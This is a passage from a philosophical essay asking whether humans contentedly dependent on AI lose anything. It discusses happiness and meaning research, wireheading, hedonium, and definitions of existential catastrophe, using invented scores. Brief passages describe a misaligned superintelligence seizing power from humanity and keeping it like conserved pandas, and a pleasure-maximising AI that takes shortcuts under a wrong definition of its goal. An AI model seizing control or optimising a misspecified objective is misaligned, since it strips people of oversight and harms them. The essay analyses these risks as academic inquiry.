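Psychologists have used surveys to try to separate happiness from meaning. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed 397 adults online three times over a month, asking how far they agreed with statements such as "In general I consider myself happy" and "In general I consider my life to be meaningful". The answers were closely correlated, at 0.63 and 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then looked at what went with happiness among people who found their lives equally meaningful, and what went with meaning among people who were equally happy.

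| | Correlation with happiness | Correlation with meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Finds life easy | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Considers oneself healthy | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Has had a lot of stress | −0.47 | 0.18 |
| Tries to help people in need | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Often feels bored | −0.20 | −0.22 |

People who contentedly depended on AI would have the ease and good health that Baumeister and colleagues linked to happiness, but fewer chances to help anyone in need. Their lives would be close to the "highly happy but relatively meaningless life" that the researchers sketched from their results. Some sources of meaning would remain, however. Parents who spent more time looking after their children found their lives more meaningful, though no happier, and people who depended on AI would still have children to look after.

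Baumeister and colleagues call their findings tentative. They tested so many correlations that some would have appeared by chance, and they left out a few that made little sense to them. The results also depend on the corrections. Before the researchers controlled for meaning, people who helped others were slightly happier than people who didn't. A correlation can't show whether helping gives life meaning or whether people who find life meaningful are more willing to help. The Psychologist adds that the findings are specific to North America, and that respondents decided for themselves what "happy" and "meaningful" meant.

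For Wolf, the survey would be limited in the same way as the research on competence, because it measures only how people feel. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten points out that Bostrom's utopians could easily have overwhelming feelings of meaning, since people today get them from drugs. He thinks the problem is that such feelings might be "objectively wrong". If so, surveys could show whether contented people would miss meaning, but not whether they had it.

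### What can a welfarist say about meaning?

A welfarist can deny that lives have meaning in any sense that matters. Downes, replying to the interview with Nyholm, writes that meaning properly belongs to words and sentences, and that we decide what is meaningful, including life. If that is right, all four steps of the welfarist case stand, and contented people have lost nothing. But the welfarist must then accept some strange lives as meaningful, or as no worse for lacking meaning. A standard example is the life of a man devoted to keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on his head. Metz reports that some philosophers accept this implication. Others reply that only certain attitudes confer meaning, such as desires so central to a person that she thinks they make her life worth continuing. An AI that could make Sisyphus love his stone could presumably also give him a desire of that kind.

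Someone who denies that meaning matters also has to explain why people pursue it. In Aeon, Baumeister considers whether people want meaning only as a step towards happiness, and asks why they would then sometimes choose lives that are more meaningful than happy. A hedonist can answer, as with achievement and autonomy, that people learned to admire such lives because those lives benefited others.

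A welfarist can count meaning as part of well-being. Wolf notes that Stephen Darwall's account of welfare has much in common with her account of meaning, because he thinks people benefit profoundly from activities whose worth they can appreciate directly. Metz calls the reduction of meaning to well-being a minority view and gives two reasons against it. Van Gogh's life seems to have gained meaning from the reception of his paintings after he died, when nothing could benefit him. And people like Mother Teresa seem to gain meaning by sacrificing their own well-being. The second reason doesn't count against someone who thinks meaning is only one part of well-being. If Mother Teresa gained 10 points of meaning and gave up 30 points of comfort, she sacrificed well-being overall, even though the meaning added to it.

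On this view, step 1 of the welfarist case holds and step 2 fails, because well-being includes more than pleasure or fulfilled desire. But people in contented dependence might still have as much meaning in their lives as people have today. Wolf mentions assembly-line workers who know their work is valuable but can't identify with it or take pride in it, and whose lives may reasonably feel empty to them. Freed from that work, some of them would find something they loved. A nurse who would have spent forty years looking after patients would probably lose meaning, and nobody knows whether more people would gain meaning or lose it. Dependence looks worse compared with a future in which people kept the useful work they cared about, because the factory workers could be free in that future too, and the nurse would still have her patients.

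Wolf calls meaning a kind of value distinct from both happiness and morality, which suggests a third possibility. If meaning is also distinct from well-being, contented people could be as well off as anyone has ever been and their lives could still have lost something of value. A welfarist who accepts this has given up step 1. Meaning is easier to accept as such a value than the beauty of a Vermeer that nobody sees, because it belongs to someone's life and Wolf thinks that person has reason to want it. But if people have reason to want meaning for themselves, it is hard to see why it isn't good for them, and Wolf does say that a meaningful life is in some way good for the person who lives it. This leads back to the view that meaning is part of well-being.

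The cases that don't easily fit this are those where nobody is left to benefit, as with Van Gogh, or where the meaning belongs to no individual. A critic might say that humanity's life had a point while people were finding things out and governing themselves, and no longer has one, even though each person's life is still worth living. Metz says that most philosophers now ask only about the lives of individuals, and that very few have considered whether a nation could have meaning beyond that of its members. Some have argued that the human race could have a point even if God didn't give it one, but a critic would also have to show that humanity loses that point when it no longer looks after itself.

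## Would the hedonist replace contented humans with pure pleasure?

A hedonist need not care whether humanity has a point, but his theory makes it hard to settle for contented dependence. An AI that can cure every illness could presumably also act directly on people's brains and make them feel much better than comfort and good company do. It might produce even more pleasure by giving the land and energy people use to something other than people. If pleasure is all that matters, the hedonist has to explain why the AI shouldn't do either.

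### Rats that would not stop

"Wireheading" means stimulating the brain's reward system directly. The idea goes back to an experiment on a rat in the early 1950s. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *James Olds* (1999), the psychologist was using a hand-held button to send brief electric shocks into the rat's brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had felt the last one. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that rats would work to get such stimulation.

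Later experiments showed how hard animals would work for the stimulation. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that ran uphill over hurdles to reach the lever, endured foot shocks, or pressed it for 24 hours or more until they collapsed. By one unpublished account, a monkey gripped its device so tightly that a mechanic had to pull the device away with a motor built to retract an aeroplane's landing gear. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, rats choose the stimulation over food and water.

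Olds called these sites in the brain "pleasure centers". If he was right, a hedonist should think that a rat pressing a lever to exhaustion was doing very well.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave some of his patients a button to stimulate their own brains. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes a man known as B-19 who pressed it some 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the session ended. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. But according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 expressed no delight in the sensations, and Heath wondered whether his patient was just bad at expressing his feelings. Both accounts say that B-19 kept pressing the button, but they disagree about whether he enjoyed it, which is what a hedonist needs to know.

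### Wanting and liking

Olds himself came to have doubts. In his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that it was still unanswered whether all these effects had something like pleasure in common. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) goes further and argues that most "pleasure electrodes" caused little pleasure.

Their argument relies on judging whether a rat enjoys a taste by watching its face. Sweet tastes make rats lick their lips, as they do apes and newborn babies, and bitter tastes make rats gape and shake their heads. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to give rats a kind of brain stimulation that rats will work for, and the rats ate at least four times as much as normal. Yet they licked their lips no more than before, and sometimes gaped at pure sugar as if it were bitter. The stimulation had made them want food without making them like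 it.

Berridge (2018) explains in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that wanting, in this sense, is a dopamine-driven urge triggered by cues such as the sight of food. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped wanting to eat but liked sweetness as much as ever. In people, drugs that raise dopamine don't reliably increase pleasure. At least 15% of Parkinson's patients on certain newer medications start to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively, but they don't seem to enjoy these activities more. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a recent review, still relies on the distinction between wanting and liking.

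The rats' faces show only how much they liked the sugar, so the electrode might still have felt good in some other way, as Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge. But pressing a lever for 24 hours no longer looks like proof of pleasure. A hedonist needn't envy the rat, but he should worry about how an AI would measure contentment, because an AI that went by how eagerly people came back for more could fill the world with people like B-19.

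Wireheading remains a problem for the hedonist, because the brain does have places where stimulation seems to increase pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach call them hedonic hotspots. Each takes up about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. Opioids injected there can double or triple a rat's signs of liking a sweet taste, while the same injection just outside may increase only wanting. The hotspots also depend on one another, so suppressing one cancels the effect of stimulating another. Opioids seem to matter for human pleasure too. *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018) found that erotic pictures gave people less pleasure when their opioid receptors were blocked.

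A capable AI would therefore target the hotspots rather than dopamine. How much it could do depends on whether different pleasures share the same mechanism. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts a "bolt-on view", on which any experience becomes pleasant when a common circuit is active, with the view that each kind of pleasure has its own physiology, and finds that research so far leans towards a shared physiology. If the bolt-on view is right, an AI could make a glass of water as enjoyable as a wedding, and a hedonist would have to regard the wedding as just a more expensive way to activate the same circuit.

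### What else could the same resources do?

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources that go into it. Unlike a person with stimulated hotspots, it would need no food or bed. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word to Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*. In a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that appears in *Hedonium*, a page of quotations, an AI that cares only about pleasure fills the universe with hedonium. To save resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require, perhaps running only reward circuitry.

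Pleasure may not require much of the brain. Berridge and Kringelbach describe a six-year-old boy, born with almost no brain tissue above the thalamus, who smiled when people spoke to him and giggled when they played with him. Patients who had lobotomies in the 1950s seem to have kept most of their capacity for enjoyment.

Suppose a contented person averages +4 on the invented scale used earlier and needs 2,000 watts for her house, food and travel. A person lying in bed with electrodes that stimulate pleasure averages +10 and needs 500 watts. A unit of hedonium also averages +10, but it has no body to keep warm and needs one watt.

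| Use of 2,000 watts | Minds | Pleasure each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented person | 1 | +4 | 4 |
| People with electrodes | 4 | +10 | 40 |
| Hedonium | 2,000 | +10 | 20,000 |

These numbers are made up, but the ranking holds even if they are far off. A hedonist who gave hedonium only a 1% chance of feeling anything would still expect 200 points from it, fifty times what the contented person gets.

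He might reasonably put the chance lower than that. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. Afterwards they drank more and offered more money for the drink, but their reported mood hadn't changed. If a brain can react positively without the person feeling anything, hedonium might do the same. Bostrom's AI takes any shortcut that preserves pleasure as the AI defines it, so if the definition is wrong, it fills the universe with matter that feels nothing. This is a good reason for a hedonist to keep contented people around unless the science improves.

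The calculation assumes that all pleasures fit on one scale. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends this assumption by arguing that experiences vary along a single dimension from pain to pleasure. The calculation also leaves out the cost of making the hardware, an omission Simon Knutsson points out in Shulman's comparison of pleasure with pain.

Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, questions whether a hedonist should want the most intense pleasure. If each improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last, robots spreading through space could do more good by creating many mediocre experiences than by perfecting each planet in turn, though with limited time they would generally aim higher. For example, suppose a mind uses 4 watts just to run, plus the square of its pleasure level. At +10 it uses 104 watts, so 2,000 watts supports 19 such minds,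 for a total of 190. At +2 it uses 8 watts, so the same power supports 250 minds, for a total of 500. Contented people's pleasures are also mild, but a hedonist would still replace them, because people need things like gardens and grandchildren that these minds do not. The replacements would be less cheerful, but they would use so many fewer resources that total pleasure would be higher.

A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible can say that contented people have lost nothing compared with their ancestors, but he must also count the pleasure they could have produced and didn't. In the table, they turn 2,000 watts into 4 points when the same power could have produced 20,000. By his measure they use their resources about as badly as people do today, and if the arrangement is permanent, nobody will ever use them better.

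### Welcoming it or rejecting hedonism

Some people accept much of this. *AI, AI safety, AGI and the Hedonistic Imperative as conceived by ChatGPT* (2023), a page of ChatGPT's answers, summarises the philosopher David Pearce's Hedonistic Imperative as a plan to change the biology of humans and animals to abolish suffering and give them greater well-being than they can have now. The plan changes people without replacing them. If it raised a contented woman from +4 to +9 for 80 years, her total would go from 320 to 720, and she could keep her friends and children. A hedonist who finds hedonium too strange to take seriously would still struggle to explain why she should go without those 400 points.

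Other hedonists accept the replacement. They combine hedonism with the total view, which holds that, other things equal, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so additional happy lives add value. An entry on LessWrong notes that some people think a universe of hedonium would be a good thing, while others treat its undesirability as evidence that happiness isn't all we value. Those who welcome it can say that we picture hedonium from the outside, as rows of warm processors, when everything good about it is in its experience. That is a fair warning about our reactions, but judging by Inglis's survey about a future of constant pleasure for everyone, few people share their enthusiasm.

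Yudkowsky (2007) rejects hedonism in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He argues that happiness can follow from everything we do without being our only reason for doing it. If he takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post, for example, he is glad to lose the headache, but that isn't why he is writing.

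Yudkowsky thinks a discovery's value depends on someone caring about it, and that full value requires both a real discovery and someone who takes joy in it. He also values freedom, and wants to know whether people in the future "got there as a result of their own efforts". He says becoming "a pleasure center in a vat" would waste humanity's potential.

A hedonist can reply that Yudkowsky has told us what he wants, and that people often want things that do them no good. But it is a serious objection to any theory that it ranks hedonium above every human life there has ever been, and most people will think it more likely that the theory is wrong than that the ranking is right.

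Rejecting hedonium gives critics of contented dependence only limited support. Hedonium has no friendships, no memories and nobody to talk to, but contented people have all of these, so someone who rejects hedonium because it lacks them can still accept contented dependence. Yudkowsky couldn't, because he cares whether an "external puppet master" arranged people's lives, even if they never find out.

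### Ways to stop at contented people

A welfarist who defends contented dependence therefore needs a theory that rejects hedonium but still implies that these people have lost nothing. One option is to keep hedonism and drop the total view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists prudential hedonism, which concerns what is good for a person, separately from hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much pleasure as we can. A hedonist could combine prudential hedonism with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it or would exist anyway. Creating hedonium does nothing for such people, and killing them to make room for it deprives them of years of pleasure.

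This saves contented people from replacement, but they could still be happier themselves. If the AI could raise a woman from +4 to +9 and doesn't, that is worse for someone who exists. The restricted hedonist must therefore favor Pearce's plan, or the electrodes if they work better. He can defend contented dependence only as a stage on the way to greater pleasure, or if it already includes as much pleasure as human brains can bear.

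A desire theorist can more easily reject the replacement, because contented people presumably don't want electrodes and would hate to become hedonium. But she has to say which kind of wanting counts. B-19 pressed his button 1,500 times and got what he was after every time, so a crude desire theory implies that the session was very good for him. Berridge distinguishes the urge that dopamine drives from ordinary, cognitive wanting, which depends on what someone remembers and expects of a goal. A desire theorist can count only the cognitive kind.

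She also has to drop the total view. The EA Forum's entry mentions "utilitronium", which can mean matter that satisfies as many preferences as possible. A tiny mind whose only wish was for a light to stay on would take far fewer resources to satisfy than a woman who wants a garden, friends and a blue ceiling. If only the desires of people who exist or would exist anyway count, the AI has no reason to replace the woman with such minds for the sake of their desires, and whether it should change her life depends on what she wants. This supports contented dependence better than restricted hedonism does, but only if her desires are good evidence of what benefits her, which is doubtful if the AI shaped them. The wish of many people alive today for humanity to govern itself would also count.

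A pluralist, who believes in several goods, can object that hedonium has only one of them. But as Pummer (2017) observes, most pluralists agree with hedonists that pleasure is good for people, and just think other things are too. Suppose a contented person scores 4 for pleasure, 3 for friendship and 1 for achievement, for a total of 8. Hedonium still scores 20,000. To avoid concluding that hedonium is better, the pluralist has to add that pleasure has little value, or adds value only up to some limit, in a mind that has nothing else.

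She can reasonably say that, but then she has to explain why pleasure keeps its full value in people who have friends but no control over their world. Her list of goods would have to include friendship and either leave out the goods that dependence takes away or give them little weight. That list may be correct, but by adopting it she gives up the hedonist version of step 2 and has to answer the objections from achievement, autonomy and meaning again.

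The hedonist's last way to avoid replacing contented humans is to hold that no state is better than perfect contentment. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes views of this kind. If we are moved mainly by the wish to get rid of bothersome needs, there may be no pleasure beyond having none, and Epicurus's view of pleasure has the same implication. Hedonium could then at best equal a contented person.

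The reply that pleasure only fills a need supports the welfarist case more directly than any other, but it is hard to accept. Rats that already liked sugar showed two or three times as many signs of liking it when researchers stimulated a hotspot in the brain, which is at least awkward for this view. And if the best possible state is one in which nothing bothers you, it is hard to see what a painless death takes away, so a welfarist who argued this way would have to say that humanity would lose nothing by dying out painlessly.

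A more modest version, which philosophers call satisficing, accepts that more pleasure would be better but denies that anyone has to provide it once people have a sufficient amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this view when it describes a person's good as a "maximal or sufficient balance" of pleasure over displeasure. A satisficer can say that the AI does nothing wrong by leaving people at +4, but not that they are missing nothing, because he agrees that +9 would be better for them.

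The hedonist also has to say how much pleasure is enough. If he says +4, he should explain why it isn't +2, which many people may already reach without AI, or +8. He might answer that at +4 people have what makes a good human life, such as love, health and time for their children. That sounds right, but a hedonist can't use this answer because it isn't based on how much pleasure they feel.

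## Does contented dependence fit the definitions of existential catastrophe?

Someone can think that contented people would be better off at +9 than at +4 without thinking it a catastrophe if they stay at +4. But AI safety researchers list enfeeblement among the hazards that could lead to an existential catastrophe, and under some definitions a future can be an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it is happy.

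Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, because an extinct species has no potential left.

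Both definitions cover more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom includes our evolved or redesigned successors, and Ord includes any new moral agents we create. So if the AI systems that looked after people were conscious and lived rich lives of their own, the future could be very good even if its humans did very little. To set that possibility aside, suppose that the AI feels nothing and adds no value of its own.

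### Happy minds with something missing

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, which he defines as close to the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a badly flawed way. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.

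For Bostrom, a technologically mature civilisation doesn't have to use its technologies, as long as it could quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. A civilisation of superintelligent machines could be mature in this sense. People in contented dependence couldn't build a power station themselves, but if the AI has such powers and counts as part of their civilisation, flawed realization is the most natural class for contented dependence.

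To qualify, the flaw must be "dismal" and "irremediable". Bostrom calls a flaw dismal if people can realise only a small part of the value they could otherwise have had, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly put things right later. Contented dependence is permanent by stipulation, so only the first condition is in doubt. One of his examples is a rich world of unconscious machines, with nobody to enjoy the wealth. Another, much closer to contented dependence, has a huge population of very happy minds but lacks "some other crucial ingredient" of the best possible future.

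Bostrom doesn't name the ingredient. A critic of contented dependence could suggest self-government, achievement or understanding, while a hedonist would answer that happiness is the only ingredient. Bostrom can leave this open because he accepts that classifying a future as a flawed realization requires a value judgement. He compares the concept to democracy. A jar of pebbles is obviously not a democracy, but we can't settle some other cases without judging what matters.

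In Ord's scheme, such futures fall mainly under the unrecoverable dystopia, a world with civilisation intact but locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". According to *Dystopia*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he distinguishes dystopias that nobody living in them wants, those that some want and those that most want. So a future can be an existential catastrophe even if its people approve of it. Contented dependence would be of the last kind, a desired dystopia, if it lacked most of the value the future could have had.

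Desire theorists will find that category awkward. If getting what we want is all that matters, a world that satisfies nearly everyone in it should be a good one. They could still call it a dystopia if the AI had manipulated people's desires, if those desires were badly uninformed, or if it harmed or left out others.

Even a hedonist could count some versions of the case as catastrophes because of the harm to others. Ord's account of humanity's potential includes the value of other animals and the environment, not only human welfare. Bostrom notes that if helping wild animals is important, a technologically mature civilisation that failed to help them could be a flawed realization. An AI that kept 10 billion people happy but left trillions of animals to starve might therefore be a disaster by the hedonist's own standard.

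If the AI looked after the animals as well, the hedonist would have no objection, but Ord might. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. If humanity fails, he argues, nothing we know of will be left to push the world towards the good or the just. People in contented dependence could still argue about justice, but they could act on their conclusions only if the AI agreed. In an interview with Fitch, Ord pointed out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans, whereas we can determine whether we fulfil our potential. For a welfarist, that capacity is valuable only because it leads to better lives, and a good enough AI could produce those lives without it.

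In another comparison with animals, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from humanity and then conserves us, as we have conserved giant pandas. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe, but it also stipulates that the future has close to zero value. The welfarist and her critics disagree about whether a well-kept, contented humanity would have so little value, so the example doesn't settle whether contented dependence is an existential catastrophe.

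### Measuring the loss against extinction

To answer that, we need a standard for how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests using extinction as the benchmark. On her simplest definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She defines that value as what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Because this is a difference between two outcomes, we don't have to decide which outcomes have zero value.

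The drawback is that nobody could be sure that a catastrophe had happened until the whole future had played out. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had already proposed measuring the loss in expected value instead, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Greaves refines their proposal. Leaving out some of her notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

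E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value as things stand, and X is immediate, painless extinction. The left side is what we would expect to lose if C happened, and the bracket on the right is what we would expect to lose if X happened. α is a large fraction, which she says could be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

The "if" in the formula concerns what C would cause, not what we could infer from it. Greaves illustrates the difference with a dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent. When the public finds out, the news is dreadful, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. Similarly, suppose people who depend on AI believe their descendants could always relearn what earlier generations knew, until a historian discovers in 2200 that nobody can. Her discovery would lower everyone's expectations for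 the future, but it would not itself be the catastrophe.

Suppose that the same number of people live for the same length of time whether or not they come to depend on AI. Let the expected value of the future be 100 and the value of extinction be 0, and let C be the start of permanent contented dependence. The scores below are invented.

| Judge | Value of contented dependence | Loss | More than 50%? | More than 90%? |
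|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist who expects people otherwise to be slightly happier | 95 | 5 | No | No |
| Hedonist who expects people otherwise to reach +9, not +4 | 44 | 56 | Yes | No |
| Pluralist | 40 | 60 | Yes | No |
| Critic who thinks contentment alone is worth very little | 5 | 95 | Yes | Yes |

The first hedonist answers no at both thresholds, because a loss of 5 is far less than 50. The pluralist answers yes at the lower threshold and no at the higher one. They agree about everything that happens in this future, so they disagree only because they hold different theories of well-being.

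The second hedonist shows that hedonism alone doesn't decide the answer either. If people would otherwise have used technology to raise their average pleasure from +4 to +9, contented dependence keeps only four ninths of the value, so she should call it a catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Her score is almost the same as the pluralist's, though she gives control, skill and meaning no value of their own.

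A critic who rejects step 1 of the welfarist case, and thinks that some things matter even when they benefit nobody, can use the same test. Greaves writes in a footnote that a large enough loss of value other than welfare could also count. Suppose that contented people keep 95% of the welfare and none of the other value. For the total loss to exceed 50 points, the other value must have made up at least 48 of the original 100. At the 90% threshold, it must have made up about 90. So the critic has to think that human self-government is worth roughly as much as all the happiness, love and friendship in the future put together, not just that it is valuable in itself.

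Most definitions are closer to the higher threshold. Ord leaves his threshold vague, but says that in an existential catastrophe the greater part of our potential is gone and "very little remains". Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes such a catastrophe as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. A future worth 40 out of 100 doesn't fit either description and is hard to call dismal in Bostrom's sense. A pluralist who rates contented dependence at 40 should probably call it a terrible loss, but not an existential catastrophe.

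Ordinary ideas of a good future also suggest a score well above 5. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They choose among many cultures, science advances, and the Earth is a natural paradise. The paper argues that, on the common-sense view, this future has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible one. The description doesn't specify who does the science or keeps the peace. If an AI did both, this future would be a very good version of contented dependence, and many readers would probably still like it.

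A loss can fail the test and still be important. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but permanently make the future 5% less valuable. The expected value is 99 out of 100 without the government and 95 with it, so someone who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophes would choose the government and lose 4 points. In the same way, the first hedonist should mind contented dependence as much as a 5% chance of extinction. The paper quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. Contented dependence may well be in between.

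### Which future would people have had otherwise?

The test depends on how good contented dependence is and on what we expect to happen without it. Suppose we drop the assumption that humanity lasts equally long either way, and an independent humanity has a 60% chance of destroying itself and a 40% chance of a future worth 100. The expected value of independence is then 40. The AI's care removes the risk of extinction, and the pluralist also scores contented dependence at 40, so the pluralist would have to say that it loses nothing.

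Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that on Bostrom's definition we compare ourselves with the most optimistic potential we could reach. On that comparison, the pluralist's future is still 60 points short, no matter how likely humanity was to destroy itself. Similarly, a parent whose daughter gives up a risky career for a safe and dull one could be relieved about what she probably avoided or sorry about what she might have become, depending on which comparison he makes.

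The benchmark also assumes that extinction is very bad, as Greaves acknowledges. Some people with person-affecting views doubt this, since extinction leaves no one behind to be worse off. They would need a different benchmark, because if little value is lost in extinction, losing a large fraction of that value is not much of a catastrophe either.

### A catastrophe without a date

In the most plausible stories of enfeeblement, people hand over control of the world gradually, and there is no particular day on which they lose it. Aird (2020), in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, asks whether an existential catastrophe has to be a specific event and whether it has to look catastrophic.

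Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to think in terms of events than non-events. If life never appears on a planet where it might have, it seems strange to call the billions of empty years a catastrophe. Greaves similarly suggests that humanity never settling space might not count as an event, though something that made settlement much less likely could. By that reasoning, people never taking back control is a poor candidate for a catastrophe, but people losing the ability to take it back is a better one, even if the loss took a hundred years.

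One of the definitions that Greaves considers suits slow losses well. It says that an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value of the future, calculated from objective chances, falls by a large enough fraction between them. Suppose that, on the pluralist's scale, this value falls by 10 points a decade, from 100 in 2040 to 40 in 2100. The largest proportional fall in any decade is a fifth, from 50 to 40 in the 2090s. At the 50% threshold, the sixty years together therefore contain a catastrophe, although no single decade does. That seems right, since a species that dwindled to nothing over several centuries would be just as extinct as one that an asteroid killed.

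Greaves prefers a definition based on evidential probabilities, or how likely each future is given someone's evidence. This version has trouble with a foreseeable drift. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, argues that if AI development continues on its present course, humanity may well survive and live comfortably on modest resources but never regain power. Suppose the pluralist agreed, and thought there was a 95% chance of contented dependence and a 5% chance of a future worth 100. The arrival of contented dependence would then lower expected value only from 43 to 40, or by 7%. She would have to say that no catastrophe had occurred, because she had already expected this outcome.

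Avoiding contented dependence would instead be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which the future has much more expected value than before. On the pluralist's numbers, it would raise the expected value from 43 points to 100. Greaves accepts that when a bad outcome is already almost certain, avoiding it can count as a eucatastrophe even though failing to avoid it is not a catastrophe. She also suggests judging catastrophes that we already know have happened by the evidence available at an earlier date. We could judge the drift the same way, using the evidence from before anyone expected it. Either way, the two futures differ by 60 points, and people in 2040 have the same reason to care which one they get.

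### A small chance of recovery

Contented dependence is permanent by stipulation, but nobody living in it could be certain of that. A solar storm might disable the AI and force people to learn farming again, or hobbyists might slowly work out how everything runs. Greaves considers a similar case, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance that someone will eventually overthrow it. If humanity's potential were the value of the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship would not reduce it, because that future would still be possible.

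Greaves thinks the dictatorship should still count as an existential catastrophe, because a small chance of recovery adds little expected value. A 1% chance of returning to a future worth 100 raises the pluralist's score for contented dependence only from 40 to 40.6. The chance of recovery would have to be one in six for the score to reach 50, where the loss no longer exceeds the lower threshold. If people did recover, Greaves would describe it as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. This avoids the problem that Cotton-Barratt and Ord see in Bostrom's word "permanent", since it would be odd to say that humanity had permanently lost its potential and then got it back.

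The case is harder if people could recover but don't want to. Suppose the AI keeps offering to teach people what their ancestors knew and then hand back control, and each generation declines. On one measure, humanity's potential is intact, since it could still have the better future if it acted well. Greaves rejects this measure because many of the futures that worry people are bad because we don't expect humanity to act well. If there is only a 2% chance that any generation will ever accept, the pluralist's score rises to just 41.2, and the future still keeps less than half its value.

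That may be the right verdict for a pluralist, since people who refuse to learn medicine for a thousand years end up as ignorant as people who are forbidden to learn it. But it is strange to say that people's potential has been destroyed if they could recover it by taking lessons.

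## How much future welfare could a dependent humanity forgo?

If people turn down lessons for a thousand years, they miss skills they could have learned. If they also stay on one planet for as long as it remains habitable, an enormous number of possible people will never live. A strict welfarist who accepts the total view, on which additional happy lives add value, can count those missing lives as a loss. That loss may be large enough to make contented dependence a catastrophe, even if everyone alive is happy and autonomy and achievement have no value of their own.

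### Lives that nobody gets to live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, pointed out that an advanced civilisation could use the energy stars now give off unused to support people with worthwhile lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once, so every second's delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers can run conscious human minds, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

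Bostrom still concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them ten million years late would waste at most about 1% of the available time. Raising the chance of settling them at all by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, the phrase originally meant the welfare lost through delay, but writers now often use it for the loss when expansion fails or goes wrong.

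The same reasoning makes temporary dependence look harmless. If people depended on AI for ten thousand years and then began to settle the galaxy, someone who holds the total view would hardly mind. She might even welcome the delay if it made extinction slightly less likely. She objects to dependence that keeps people on Earth permanently.

We can gauge the size of that complaint with the figures in Bostrom's 2012 paper on existential risk. He supposes that at least a billion people could live sustainably on Earth for another billion years, or at least 10¹⁸ years of life. For the reachable universe he supposes, among other things, that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. His estimates are lower bounds.

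| Future | Years of life | Lives of 100 years | Earth's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth only | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | All |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² | One part in 10¹⁶ |
| Human minds running on computers across the reachable universe | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | One part in 10³⁶ |

A happy humanity that never left Earth would produce about one part in 10¹⁶ of the biological lives open to it, or one second in 300 million years. A loss that large meets Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe, whether the threshold is 50% or 90%. A pluralist could score contented dependence at 40 out of 100 when every future had the same number of people, but on the total view it scores almost nothing once the people who could live around other stars are counted. Bostrom grants that several of his assumptions are debatable, but even if his estimate for the universe were a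 million times too high, Earth's share would be only about one part in 10¹⁰.

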